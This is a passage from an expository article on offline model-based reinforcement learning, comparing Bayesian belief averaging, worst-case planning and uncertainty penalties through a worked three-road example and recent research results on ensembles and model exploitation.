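# Beliefs over Dynamics and Worst-Case Planning in Reinforcement Learning

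## Planning when the dynamics are uncertain

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. An agent (such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game) observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new state. Planning ahead requires knowing which states each action tends to lead to. Often, though, the agent's data fit several accounts of how the environment works, and the best action under one account may be bad under another.

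Researchers commonly use three methods to plan when the dynamics are uncertain. The agent can hold a belief over candidate models of the dynamics and choose actions that do well on average across them. It can prepare for the worst model it considers plausible. Or it can plan with a single model and penalize any action whose outcome it is unsure about. These methods differ in more than their degree of caution, and on a problem with three roads and a single decision, each leads the agent to choose a different road.

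### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

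The return of a policy is the sum of rewards it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi,T)=\mathbb E_{\pi,T}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

The notation comes from *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022). It shows the return as a function of both the policy and the dynamics, which matters here because the same policy can have a high return under one set of dynamics and a low one under another.

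Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and as 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the episode ends at the next step. The agent then looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. This number, called the effective horizon, is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

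Planning methods mostly work with Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. Q-values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, which is the average of its Q-values under the policy, or the largest of them if the agent is looking for the best policy. An agent that knows $T$ can start from any guess at the values, put the guess into the right-hand side, and take the result as its new guess. This update is called a Bellman backup. Each round of backups multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ about 22 rounds cut it tenfold. But each backup uses $T$, so if $T$ is wrong, the procedure still converges at this rate, but to the wrong values.

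Now for the roads. An agent stands at a fork and will make one journey, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

- The known road leads to a place worth 50.
- The canal road leads to one of two junctions, left or right, each worth 55.
- The new road reaches a goal worth 100 with probability $p$, and otherwise yields 0.

If $p$ were 0.6, a single backup would give the new road a Q-value of $0.6\times100+0.4\times0=60$, and the agent should take it. But the agent doesn't know $p$ or which junction the canal road leads to.

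### Learning the dynamics from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that another policy collected, and it cannot try actions itself during training. The setting suits problems where learning by trial and error is costly or dangerous, and *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) mentions driving and healthcare among them.

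A model-based method fits a model $\hat T$ of the dynamics to the dataset, usually with a neural network. It then trains the policy on rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps generated by running the policy in the learned model. This lets the policy practise behaviour the dataset doesn't contain. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned inside such a model and was the first to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from offline data alone.

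For the states and actions in a dataset, observed frequencies determine what the model should predict. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data leave the model undefined everywhere else. A neural network will still output a prediction there. Many candidate dynamics therefore agree on the data but differ elsewhere. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one should treat the dynamics as a random variable rather than a single estimate.

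This kind of uncertainty differs from randomness in the environment. Even if the agent knew that $p$ was exactly 0.6, it couldn't be sure whether its next journey would succeed, and more data wouldn't help. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether $p$ is 0.2 or 0.9 is epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from a lack of data. A few hundred recorded journeys would mostly remove it.

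The two kinds of uncertainty also behave differently over many steps. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, illustrate this with a damped pendulum. Random disturbances to the pendulum vary from instant to instant, but a wrong value for the damping pushes the prediction in the same way at every instant, so the error grows into a systematic bias. They add that the classification of an uncertainty depends partly on how one sets up the problem. If a hand releases the pendulum from a slightly different angle each time, one can treat the angle of a given release as a fixed unknown, which a better sensor would reveal, or as a random draw.

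The usual tool for telling environmental randomness apart from epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, meaning several models trained separately on the same data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each member predicts a distribution over next states. The spread within a member's prediction represents environmental randomness, and disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty. Ni and colleagues tested the idea on a two-armed slot machine, using a dataset in which nobody ever pulled the second arm. The members of their ensemble agreed closely about the first arm's average payout, but their disagreement about the second's was about ten times as large.

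That is encouraging, but it is a rough gauge, because networks with the same architecture and training data can agree and all be wrong. Sale and colleagues also stress that if the model class cannot express the true dynamics, no procedure that stays inside the class will reveal this.

### How a policy exploits its model

The simplest plan is to ignore the uncertainty, take the single model $\hat T$ that fits the data best, and choose the policy with the highest $J(\pi,\hat T)$. The model's errors then do more harm than one might expect, because they can make some policies look too good and others too bad, and choosing the maximum favors those that look too good.

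Model exploitation occurs when an agent chooses a policy because its model overestimates that policy's value. Suppose an agent compares a hundred roads, each truly worth 50, using estimates that are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will typically be around 75, but the agent will get only 50 when it takes that road. A policy optimiser searches through far more than a hundred alternatives, and its model's errors are largest where data are scarcest. An agent that could still interact with the environment would try the overrated policy, do badly, and add the experience to its data. Yu and colleagues note that an offline agent never gets that correction.

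In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber measured how well a controller trained in a learned model performs in the real environment. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. From the recordings they fitted a model that predicts the next frame in compressed form and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. With the model's randomness set close to zero, the controller scored 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, where random play scores 210. At that setting the model's monsters never fired, so the controller had no fireballs to learn to avoid. In other early runs the monsters started to fire, but the controller found ways of moving that made the fireballs vanish.

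Increasing the model's randomness helped up to a point. At the best setting, the controller scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game (with very large variation from round to round). More randomness lowered the game score to 753. Extra noise makes the model harder to exploit, but it also adds uncertainty about dynamics that the data have already established.

Better models have not eliminated the problem. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates it with a maze in which a rollout reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. In robotics, where the learned model may be a video generator, *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated clip of a successful grasp next to the real attempt, which fails. A policy rewarded for such clips learns to produce them. *WoVR* also reports results for an earlier method that trains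 inside a video model, tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Starting from a policy that had seen very few demonstrations, the method raised the success rate from 36.4% to 65.4% on one group of tasks but left it unchanged at 13.8% on the group of long tasks.

What exactly counts as exploitation? Frauenknecht and colleagues describe it in the usual way, as an overestimated return: the policy looks good in the model, and its return in the environment is lower by up to some amount $C$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes a definition in terms of rankings. A model $\hat T$ is exploitable, relative to the true dynamics $T$, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

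$$J(\pi,\hat T)>J(\pi',\hat T)\quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi',T)>J(\pi,T).$$

The ranking definition seems closer to what matters for making decisions. A model that adds 40 to the value of every road overestimates badly, but an agent using it still picks the right road. If the truth is $p=0.2$, a model with $p=0.9$ values the new road at 90, above the known road's 50, so an agent using it takes the new road and collects 20 on average. A model that has the canal road going to the wrong junction gets the next state completely wrong, but the agent loses no reward.

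*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that reversals are close to unavoidable. The proof covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that leave room to adjust every action probability slightly. On such a set, the model either reproduces the true ranking exactly or reverses at least one pair of policies outright, unless all policies are tied in the model's ranking or the true ranking. Restricting attention to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out such reversals.

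This sounds more alarming than it is. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, not that an optimiser will land on it, and the reversal could be tiny. How large it can get depends on the horizon. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any single action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no pair of policies can suffer a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ (larger, that is, on both sides of the disagreement) as long as the effective horizon is at most

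$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\tfrac12\left[(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}\right].$$

If a model is 99% right at every step, then $\delta=0.01$. For effective horizons of up to 11 steps, the formula rules out reversals larger than 1. At 100 steps, it rules out only those larger than about 50, and the maximum possible return is 100. The bound is tight, so some pairs of dynamics do produce reversals that large. The result on LIBERO's long tasks fits this pattern, though a single benchmark can't establish that the horizon was the cause.

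### Three responses, three roads

One response is to repair the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do this by collecting judgements about which of two rollouts looks more physically plausible. In their experiments, with 1,600 such labels from an automatic judge, they raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in mid-sized mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. This approach requires new information, while the three responses below use only the data already available.

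The agent can average over a belief $b$, a probability distribution over candidate dynamics. Ideally $b$ is the Bayesian posterior, that is, what remains of the agent's initial belief after it has taken the data into account. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim b}\big[J(\pi,T)\big].$$

It can instead take the minimum over an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets as all the plausible transition probabilities, for instance those consistent with the historical data:

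$$\max_\pi\;\min_{T\in\mathcal U}\;J(\pi,T).$$

Or it can plan in one learned model $\hat T$ and subtract a penalty, replacing the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the agent is about the outcome of an action and $\lambda$ sets how much that should count.

Ni and colleagues compare the average with the minimum and observe that, if $\mathcal U$ contains just the candidates that are possible under $b$, no policy's average can fall below its minimum. However, the policy with the highest average need not be the one with the highest minimum.

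Suppose three candidate dynamics remain plausible given the agent's data. For each one, the table lists its weight in the agent's belief, the junction where the canal road ends, and the value of every road. The last three rows show the results of applying the three responses.

| | Weight | Canal road ends at | New road | Canal road | Known road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.2$ | 0.2 | left junction | 20 | 55 | 50 |
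| $p=0.6$ | 0.3 | left junction | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| $p=0.9$ | 0.5 | right junction | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Belief average | | | **67** | 55 | 50 |
| Worst case | | | 20 | **55** | 50 |
| Average minus penalty | | | about 40 | 5 | **50** |

The average for the new road is $0.2\times20+0.3\times60+0.5\times90=67$, so an agent that maximizes the average takes it. The worst case for the new road is 20, so an agent that maximizes the worst case over all three candidates takes the canal road.

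To calculate the penalty, we can use the belief-weighted average of the candidates as the single learned model. Under this model, the new road succeeds with probability 0.67 and the canal road ends at each junction with probability 0.5. We set $u$ to the standard deviation, across the weighted candidates, of the probability of the next state, and $\lambda$ to 100. On the new road, the probabilities of success are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the penalty lowers the road's value from 67 to about 40. On the canal road, the probability of reaching the left junction is 1 under two of the candidates, which together hold half the weight, and 0 under the other. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5, the highest possible for a probability, and the road's value drops from 55 to 5. The candidates agree about the known road, so its value stays at 50 and it is the best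 choice.

Two of these answers depend on a choice the agent made beforehand. If it drops $p=0.2$ from the uncertainty set, the new road's worst case rises to 60, and the agent chooses the new road under worst-case planning too. If $\lambda$ is below about 63, it also chooses the new road after applying the penalty.

Even so, the penalised choice as it stands is flawed. The canal road is worth 5 more than the known road under every candidate, so the agent can be certain it is better without knowing which candidate is true. The agent takes the known road anyway because $u$ depends on where a road might lead, not on what those places are worth. Guo and colleagues object to reward penalties for this reason. They argue that when the candidates disagree about the next state but everything that follows is much the same, the action deserves no special treatment.

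Neither the new road nor the canal road is better for all three values of $p$. Compared with the canal road, the new road gains 35 if $p=0.9$, gains 5 if $p=0.6$, and loses 35 if $p=0.2$. An agent that trusts its weights and cares about the average should take the new road, but one that doubts the weights or couldn't tolerate the loss has a reason to take the canal road.

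## Holding a belief over dynamics and evaluating a policy by sampling from it

An agent gets weights such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior $P_0(T)$, the probability it gives each candidate before seeing any data. For each candidate it then works out the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded next states if that candidate were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives the posterior:

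$$b(T)=\frac{P_0(T)\prod_i T(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}{\sum_{\tilde T}P_0(\tilde T)\prod_i \tilde T(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}$$

The products run over all transitions in the dataset. The formula leaves out the data-collecting policy's action probabilities because they are the same under every candidate and cancel. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also include the rewards in the likelihood, for agents that don't know the reward function either.

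### Updating by counting

In small problems, the agent can update its belief by simple addition. Suppose it starts by treating every $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the new road, and its dataset contains eight journeys on that road, six of them successful. The likelihood of a given $p$ is proportional to $p^6(1-p)^2$. Since the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape, which is a Beta$(7,3)$ distribution. In general, a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ prior followed by $k$ successes and $m$ failures gives a Beta$(\alpha+k,\beta+m)$ posterior.

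The posterior mean is $7/(7+3)=0.7$, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the dataset had 60 successes in 80 journeys, the posterior would be Beta$(61,21)$, with a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both means are slightly below the observed success rate of 0.75 because the flat prior counts as one extra success and one extra failure.

The Dirichlet distribution does the same for an action with more than two possible next states. Suppose a road can end at three places, and the prior gives each a count of 1. Of five recorded journeys, four ended at the first place, one at the second and none at the third. The posterior counts are then 5, 2 and 1, so the agent predicts the three places with probabilities 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The third probability comes entirely from the prior, and would be about 0.02 if the prior counts were 0.1 instead of 1.

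An agent in a finite MDP can keep one Dirichlet distribution for every pair of state and action. If the distributions are independent, the posterior for a pair that doesn't occur in the data equals the prior. The belief is therefore most arbitrary where, as the Doom experiment showed, a policy can do the most damage. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a sharper version of this with a construction in which all the data come from one place and a hidden coin affects only what happens in another. No amount of further data from the first place changes the belief about the second, but one observation from the second reveals the result of the coin. Similarly, the agent would learn about $p$ from a few hundred more journeys only if they used the new road.

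### Using an ensemble as the belief

Counting fails for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements, because no state occurs twice. A neural network can generalise from one state to similar ones, but computing the exact posterior over its weights is typically infeasible. Researchers therefore use the $N$ members of an ensemble as the candidates, each with probability $1/N$.

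The basic recipe, a "deep ensemble", makes its networks differ by starting them from different random weights and showing them the data in different orders. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a variant in which each member also counts each observation a random number of times, once on average, as if it had its own version of the dataset. Fellows and colleagues use randomised priors, which add a fixed random function to each member's output. Training can cancel that function where there are data, but the members continue to disagree elsewhere.

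*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that a deep ensemble averages exactly over a Bayesian posterior, provided that the prior is learned from the same data and can take any shape. The learned prior puts all its mass on the networks that fit the data best, so the posterior equals the prior. Any other distribution over the best-fitting networks satisfies the theorem equally well, so the theorem gives no reason to weight the ensemble members equally or to think that training finds a representative selection of the best-fitting networks.

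Deep ensembles fall short of the usual standard, which is the posterior computed from a prior fixed in advance. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies them to El Niño, notes that they don't converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members, because each member is at a local optimum. It adds that they still outperform variational inference, the common alternative of fitting a simple distribution to the posterior.

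*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers one explanation for their success. Jain and Bates retrained classifiers both with new random seeds and on randomly reweighted datasets. They prove that the total variation from both sources approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the data grow. A deep ensemble captures only the variation from seeds, but in their experiments that was the larger part. The proof assumes that the data eventually identify a single best setting of the weights, but large networks usually have many settings that fit equally well.

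For models with more parameters than data points, the theory is less kind. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature regressors, which are roughly networks in which only the last layer learns. They show that the variance between members measures how far a member's prediction is from that of an infinitely wide model. So it indicates what a bigger network would change, which is a different question from what more data would change. Young derives a formula for the variance when the members fit their data exactly:

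$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the random initial weights, and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the new input $x_\star$ that the training inputs leave unconstrained. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the variance even when the data are unchanged. But the variance is zero where the data determine the answer, and it grows with distance from the data. Such an ensemble would therefore probably rank predictions by reliability well but quantify that reliability poorly.

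Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found roughly this for a published ensemble of five models of a four-legged robot. In 100-step forecasts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But even one step ahead, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied.

Ranking by disagreement can also fail. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict compressed versions of camera images from a simulated robot pushing a block. Making the floor slippery raised the error in the block's predicted position to 2.8 times its previous level, but lowered the networks' disagreement by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The test was hard because the simulated world changed after training and none of the networks used the block's responses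 to earlier pushes. But reweighting the networks would not have helped, since none of them could represent the change.

Long rollouts add a further difficulty for these models. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) observed in *Biased Dreams* that, in a widely used type of world model that also works on compressed images, imagined rollouts starting from unfamiliar states tend to drift back to familiar ones. The ensemble members then agree again, although the rollout no longer matches the environment.

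Larger ensembles seem to help. Ni and colleagues varied the ensemble size in their algorithm, NEUBAY, which trains a policy to do well on average over the ensemble. The table shows scores on several collections of offline datasets, scaled so that 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The locomotion tasks in the D4RL and NeoRL benchmark suites involve simulated robots that run, walk or hop. In Adroit a robotic hand handles objects, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot navigates a maze.

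| | 100 members | 20 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | **80.1** | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| NeoRL locomotion | **64.7** | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| D4RL Adroit (3 tasks) | **42.2** | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| D4RL AntMaze (4 tasks) | **43.2** | 33.2 | 28.8 |

A drop of 14 points on D4RL locomotion is substantial, given that five members had been a common choice. But a poorer belief may not be the only cause. Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings with 100 members and kept them for the smaller ensembles. NEUBAY also ends a rollout when disagreement passes a threshold, so changing the ensemble changes the length of the rollouts as well as the quality of the belief.

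### Keeping a model or redrawing it

To evaluate a fixed policy $\pi$ under a fixed belief, the agent runs imagined rollouts, using a candidate drawn from the belief to generate each next state. With per-episode sampling, the agent draws a candidate at the start and keeps it until the episode ends. With per-step sampling, it draws a new candidate at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) introduced these methods as TS∞ and TS1, respectively, where TS stands for trajectory sampling.

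They give different probabilities to the same sequence of states. Leaving out the action probabilities, which are the same for both, these are

$$\text{per episode:}\;\;\sum_T b(T)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\qquad\quad\text{per step:}\;\;\prod_t\sum_T b(T)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The sum inside the per-step product is just the average of the candidates' next-state probabilities:

$$\bar T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_T b(T)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

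This average, the predictive dynamics, is itself a perfectly ordinary set of dynamics. (It served as the single learned model in the penalty calculation for the three roads.) Per-step sampling is therefore the same as planning in one MDP whose dynamics are $\bar T$, and all the usual machinery applies. The Bellman operator, which performs one round of backups, is

$$(\mathcal B\,Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar T(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

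To see why repeated backups converge, apply $\mathcal B$ to two different guesses, $Q$ and $U$. The rewards cancel in the difference, leaving $\gamma$ times a weighted average of $Q(s',a')-U(s',a')$. The weights are probabilities, so the average can't exceed the largest gap between the two guesses, and

$$\max_{s,a}\lvert\mathcal BQ-\mathcal BU\rvert\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_{s,a}\lvert Q-U\rvert$$

An operator with this property is a contraction, so repeated backups converge from any initial guess to the same fixed point, the value of $\pi$ under $\bar T$. The argument works only if the weights $b(T)$ stay the same from one backup to the next. If they depend on $Q$, as in methods that deliberately give bad outcomes more weight, convergence needs a separate proof.

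For a single journey, per-episode and per-step sampling both give the new road a value of 67, because there is only one step at which to draw. Suppose instead that the agent must cross the new road twice in a row to earn the 100, and that each crossing succeeds with the same probability $p$. The fixed policy is to try both crossings.

| | Weight | Both crossings succeed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
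| $p=0.2$ | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| $p=0.6$ | 0.3 | 0.36 | 36 |
| $p=0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.81 | 81 |
| Keep the model | | $\mathbb E[p^2]=0.521$ | **52.1** |
| Redraw it | | $(\mathbb E[p])^2=0.449$ | **44.9** |

The gap of 7.2 is 100 times the variance of $p$, since $\mathbb E[p^2]-(\mathbb E[p])^2$ is what variance means. If the only alternative were the known road, worth 50, an agent that keeps the model would take the new road and an agent that redraws it would not. (With the canal road available at 55, both would take that.)

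Updating the belief after the first crossing also gives the 52.1. A successful first crossing is evidence for a high $p$, so Bayes' rule moves the weights from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to about 0.06, 0.27 and 0.67. The chance of a second success rises from 0.67 to 0.78, and multiplying 0.67 by 0.78 gives 0.52. Per-step sampling omits this update and uses 0.67 both times. An agent could also change its plan after the first crossing, but the two methods disagree even if the plan stays fixed.

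The same effect explains why per-episode values don't satisfy a simple Bellman equation like the one above. Within each candidate, the value at the fork is the probability of getting across times the value of being on the other side. Both are higher in candidates with a higher $p$, so the average value at the fork depends on their covariance, which we can't calculate from their averages alone.

The gap can get much larger over long horizons. If the agent needed ten successes in a row, keeping the model would give 17.6 and redrawing it would give 1.8. In some problems, though, redrawing gives the higher value. If one success in two attempts were enough to earn the 100, keeping the model would give 81.9 and redrawing it would give 89.1, because two failures are more likely when $p$ is the same for both attempts.

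They do agree in a multi-step problem if no episode uses the same state and action twice and the belief treats the dynamics of different state-action pairs as independent, as it does when an agent keeps separate Dirichlet counts for each pair. A learned model of a physical system rarely has this independence, because a parameter such as the pendulum's damping affects the dynamics in every state.

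The real environment has one fixed set of dynamics, so per-episode sampling estimates the belief average $\mathbb E_{T\sim b}[J(\pi,T)]$ from the previous section. Per-step sampling instead evaluates the policy in an environment whose dynamics change at random at every step. It remains popular because the agent can store a single Q-value for each state and action and use standard algorithms. Lin and colleagues train their policies with per-step sampling, while Ni and colleagues keep one model for each rollout.

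It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning control* (2023), on controlling systems that obey partial differential equations, found no significant difference between the two. Its agent learned from a pool of transitions generated by several models, a design meant to have much the same effect as switching models at each step. I wouldn't generalise from one problem and one design.

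A cruder scheme, used in the robot ensemble that Singh tested, averages the members' predictions at each step and gives every member that average as its next input. This keeps the members' trajectories from diverging, so at 100 steps only 4.6% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the share to 33%. Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so the effect on reward is unknown. *HopCast* (2025) also reports that trajectory sampling was better calibrated on average than passing on only the mean.

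Per-episode sampling also has the advantage of producing a value for each candidate (20, 60 and 90 for a single journey on the new road), whereas averaging the dynamics first leaves only the 67. Fellows and colleagues estimate a policy's return as the median over rollouts in sampled models, and use the spread of such values to judge, before deployment, how far to trust the estimate. On standard simulated-robot datasets, the estimate's average error was less than a quarter of that of an established method that fits a value function directly to the data.

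### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is easy to mistake for per-episode sampling because it also draws a model from the belief. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy in the real environment. It then updates the belief with what it has seen and draws again. Per-episode sampling tests one policy against many drawn models without acting in the real environment.

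At the fork, the Thompson agent draws $p=0.2$ with probability 0.2. It then takes the canal road, because that road is worth 55 and the new road would be worth only 20. If it draws $p=0.6$ or $p=0.9$, it takes the new road. It therefore takes the new road 80% of the time, and its expected value under its own belief is $0.8\times67+0.2\times55=64.6$. An agent that maximises the average always takes the new road and expects 67.

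In return for the loss of 2.4, the agent gets variety in its choices. Over many journeys, an agent that keeps trying whatever might be best will find out what is best, and there are guarantees on how much reward it loses while learning. The variety has no benefit for a single journey, or for an offline agent that can't learn anything further.

With neural networks, the agent can draw a member of an ensemble instead of a posterior sample. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) describes this procedure for problems with one decision at a time. The agent draws $M$ models from the prior. At each step, it picks one at random, takes the best action under that model, and updates all $M$ models with the observed reward, adding different random noise for each. The noise keeps the models from all converging on the same estimate too soon.

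Lin and colleagues describe their method as a variant of Thompson sampling. I find the label a bit misleading, since they train one shared policy on transitions from all the sampled models and never compute the best policy for any single model.

### How many draws are enough

An estimate from random draws has a standard error that shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many. With per-episode sampling there are two things to draw, the models and the rollouts within each model. Suppose the agent draws $M$ models and simulates $K$ single journeys on the new road in each. The variance of its estimate is

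$$\frac{721}{M}+\frac{1490}{MK}$$

The 721 is the variance of the road's value across candidates, and the 1,490 is the average variance of a journey's outcome when $p$ is known. Sampling more journeys per model reduces only the second term. With five models and unlimited journeys in each, the standard error is still 12, as large as the difference between the new road's 67 and the canal road's 55. With 100 models it would be 2.7.

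The calculation assumes that the models are independent draws from the belief, but the members of a neural ensemble are not. Still, it suggests one reason why five members may be too few even if each is a good model. For a fixed number of simulated journeys, it is best to simulate each one with a different model, but each new neural model requires another training run.

Under per-step sampling, the agent can draw one candidate at each backup instead of averaging over all of them. It computes the backup under that candidate and moves its current Q-value a small way towards the result. Lin and colleagues show that the single-draw backup is correct on average and that its variance can't exceed the square of the largest possible Q-value. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the noise averages out and the Q-values converge to those of the predictive dynamics.

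There is also a bound on the error from replacing the full belief with $k$ sampled models at every backup. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, prove that, with equal weights and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's value is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2k}\ln\frac{2\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{\delta}}$$

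where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert$ is the number of state-action pairs. The error again falls with the square root of the number of models. As a guide to how many one needs, however, the bound is hopeless. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of at most 1, a thousand state-action pairs and $\delta=0.05$, it takes about 21 million models to guarantee an error below 10, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. NEUBAY's results with 100 models show that the worst case is not typical.

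None of these results covers errors in the belief itself. If the agent wrongly gives $p=0.9$ a weight of 0.9, drawing more samples only brings its estimate closer to the wrong number. *HopCast* describes a similar problem in practice, where adding members to an ensemble sometimes stops widening its uncertainty while its predictions are still overconfident.

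## Policies that adapt as they learn which dynamics are true

Suppose the agent at the fork makes one journey today and another tomorrow, and its total reward is the sum of the two. It doesn't know the new road's success probability $p$, but $p$ is the same on both days. The new road has the highest average reward today, at 67. If the agent takes it and fails, should it try again tomorrow?

A failure has probability 0.8 if $p=0.2$, 0.4 if $p=0.6$ and 0.1 if $p=0.9$. Bayes' rule therefore moves the weights from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.15. The new road's average drops to about 45, so the agent should switch to the canal road, which is worth 55. After a success, the new road's average rises to about 78, and the agent should take it again. On average, this plan earns

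$$\underbrace{67}_{\text{today}}+\underbrace{100\times0.521}_{\text{success, then new road}}+\underbrace{0.33\times55}_{\text{failure, then canal road}}=137.25$$

where 0.521 is the probability that both journeys on the new road succeed. The table compares this plan with two that ignore the first day's outcome.

| | New road, canal road after a failure | New road twice | Canal road twice |
|---|---|---|---|
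| $p=0.2$ | 68 | 40 | **110** |
| $p=0.6$ | 118 | **120** | 110 |
| $p=0.9$ | 176.5 | **180** | 110 |
| Belief average, same $p$ on both days | **137.25** | 134 | 110 |
| Belief average, $p$ redrawn each day | 130.0 | **134** | 110 |

The plan in the first column is an adaptive policy, meaning its action depends on what has happened so far as well as on the current state. It has the highest average of the three plans, although it isn't the best under any single candidate. An agent that knew $p$ in advance would average 148, so adapting recovers 3.25 of the 14 points lost by not knowing $p$.

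If nature redrew $p$ every day, switching would be a mistake, because yesterday's failure would not be evidence about today. Per-step sampling likewise produces a plan in which the agent never sees a reason to switch.

A worst-case planner can take the canal road twice and earn 110 under all three candidates, and no plan earns more than that if $p=0.2$. The canal road also reveals something about the dynamics, because it ends at the right junction only if $p=0.9$. The agent could therefore take the canal road today, then take the new road tomorrow if it reached the right junction and the canal road again if it didn't. This plan would earn 110, 110 or 145 under the three candidates, and 127.5 on average. Both plans have a worst case of 110, so a planner that considers only the minimum ranks the plan that uses this information no higher than the one that ignores it.

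### The dynamics as a hidden part of the state

An MDP with known dynamics always has an optimal memoryless policy, because the current state contains everything that matters for the future. Memory still helps at the fork, even though the agent can see exactly where it is. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain this by treating the true dynamics as a part of the state that the agent can't see.

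They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is a decision problem in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. Here the full state is a pair $(s,T)$. Nature draws $T$ from the belief at the start of an episode, the agent observes only $s$, and $T$ never changes:

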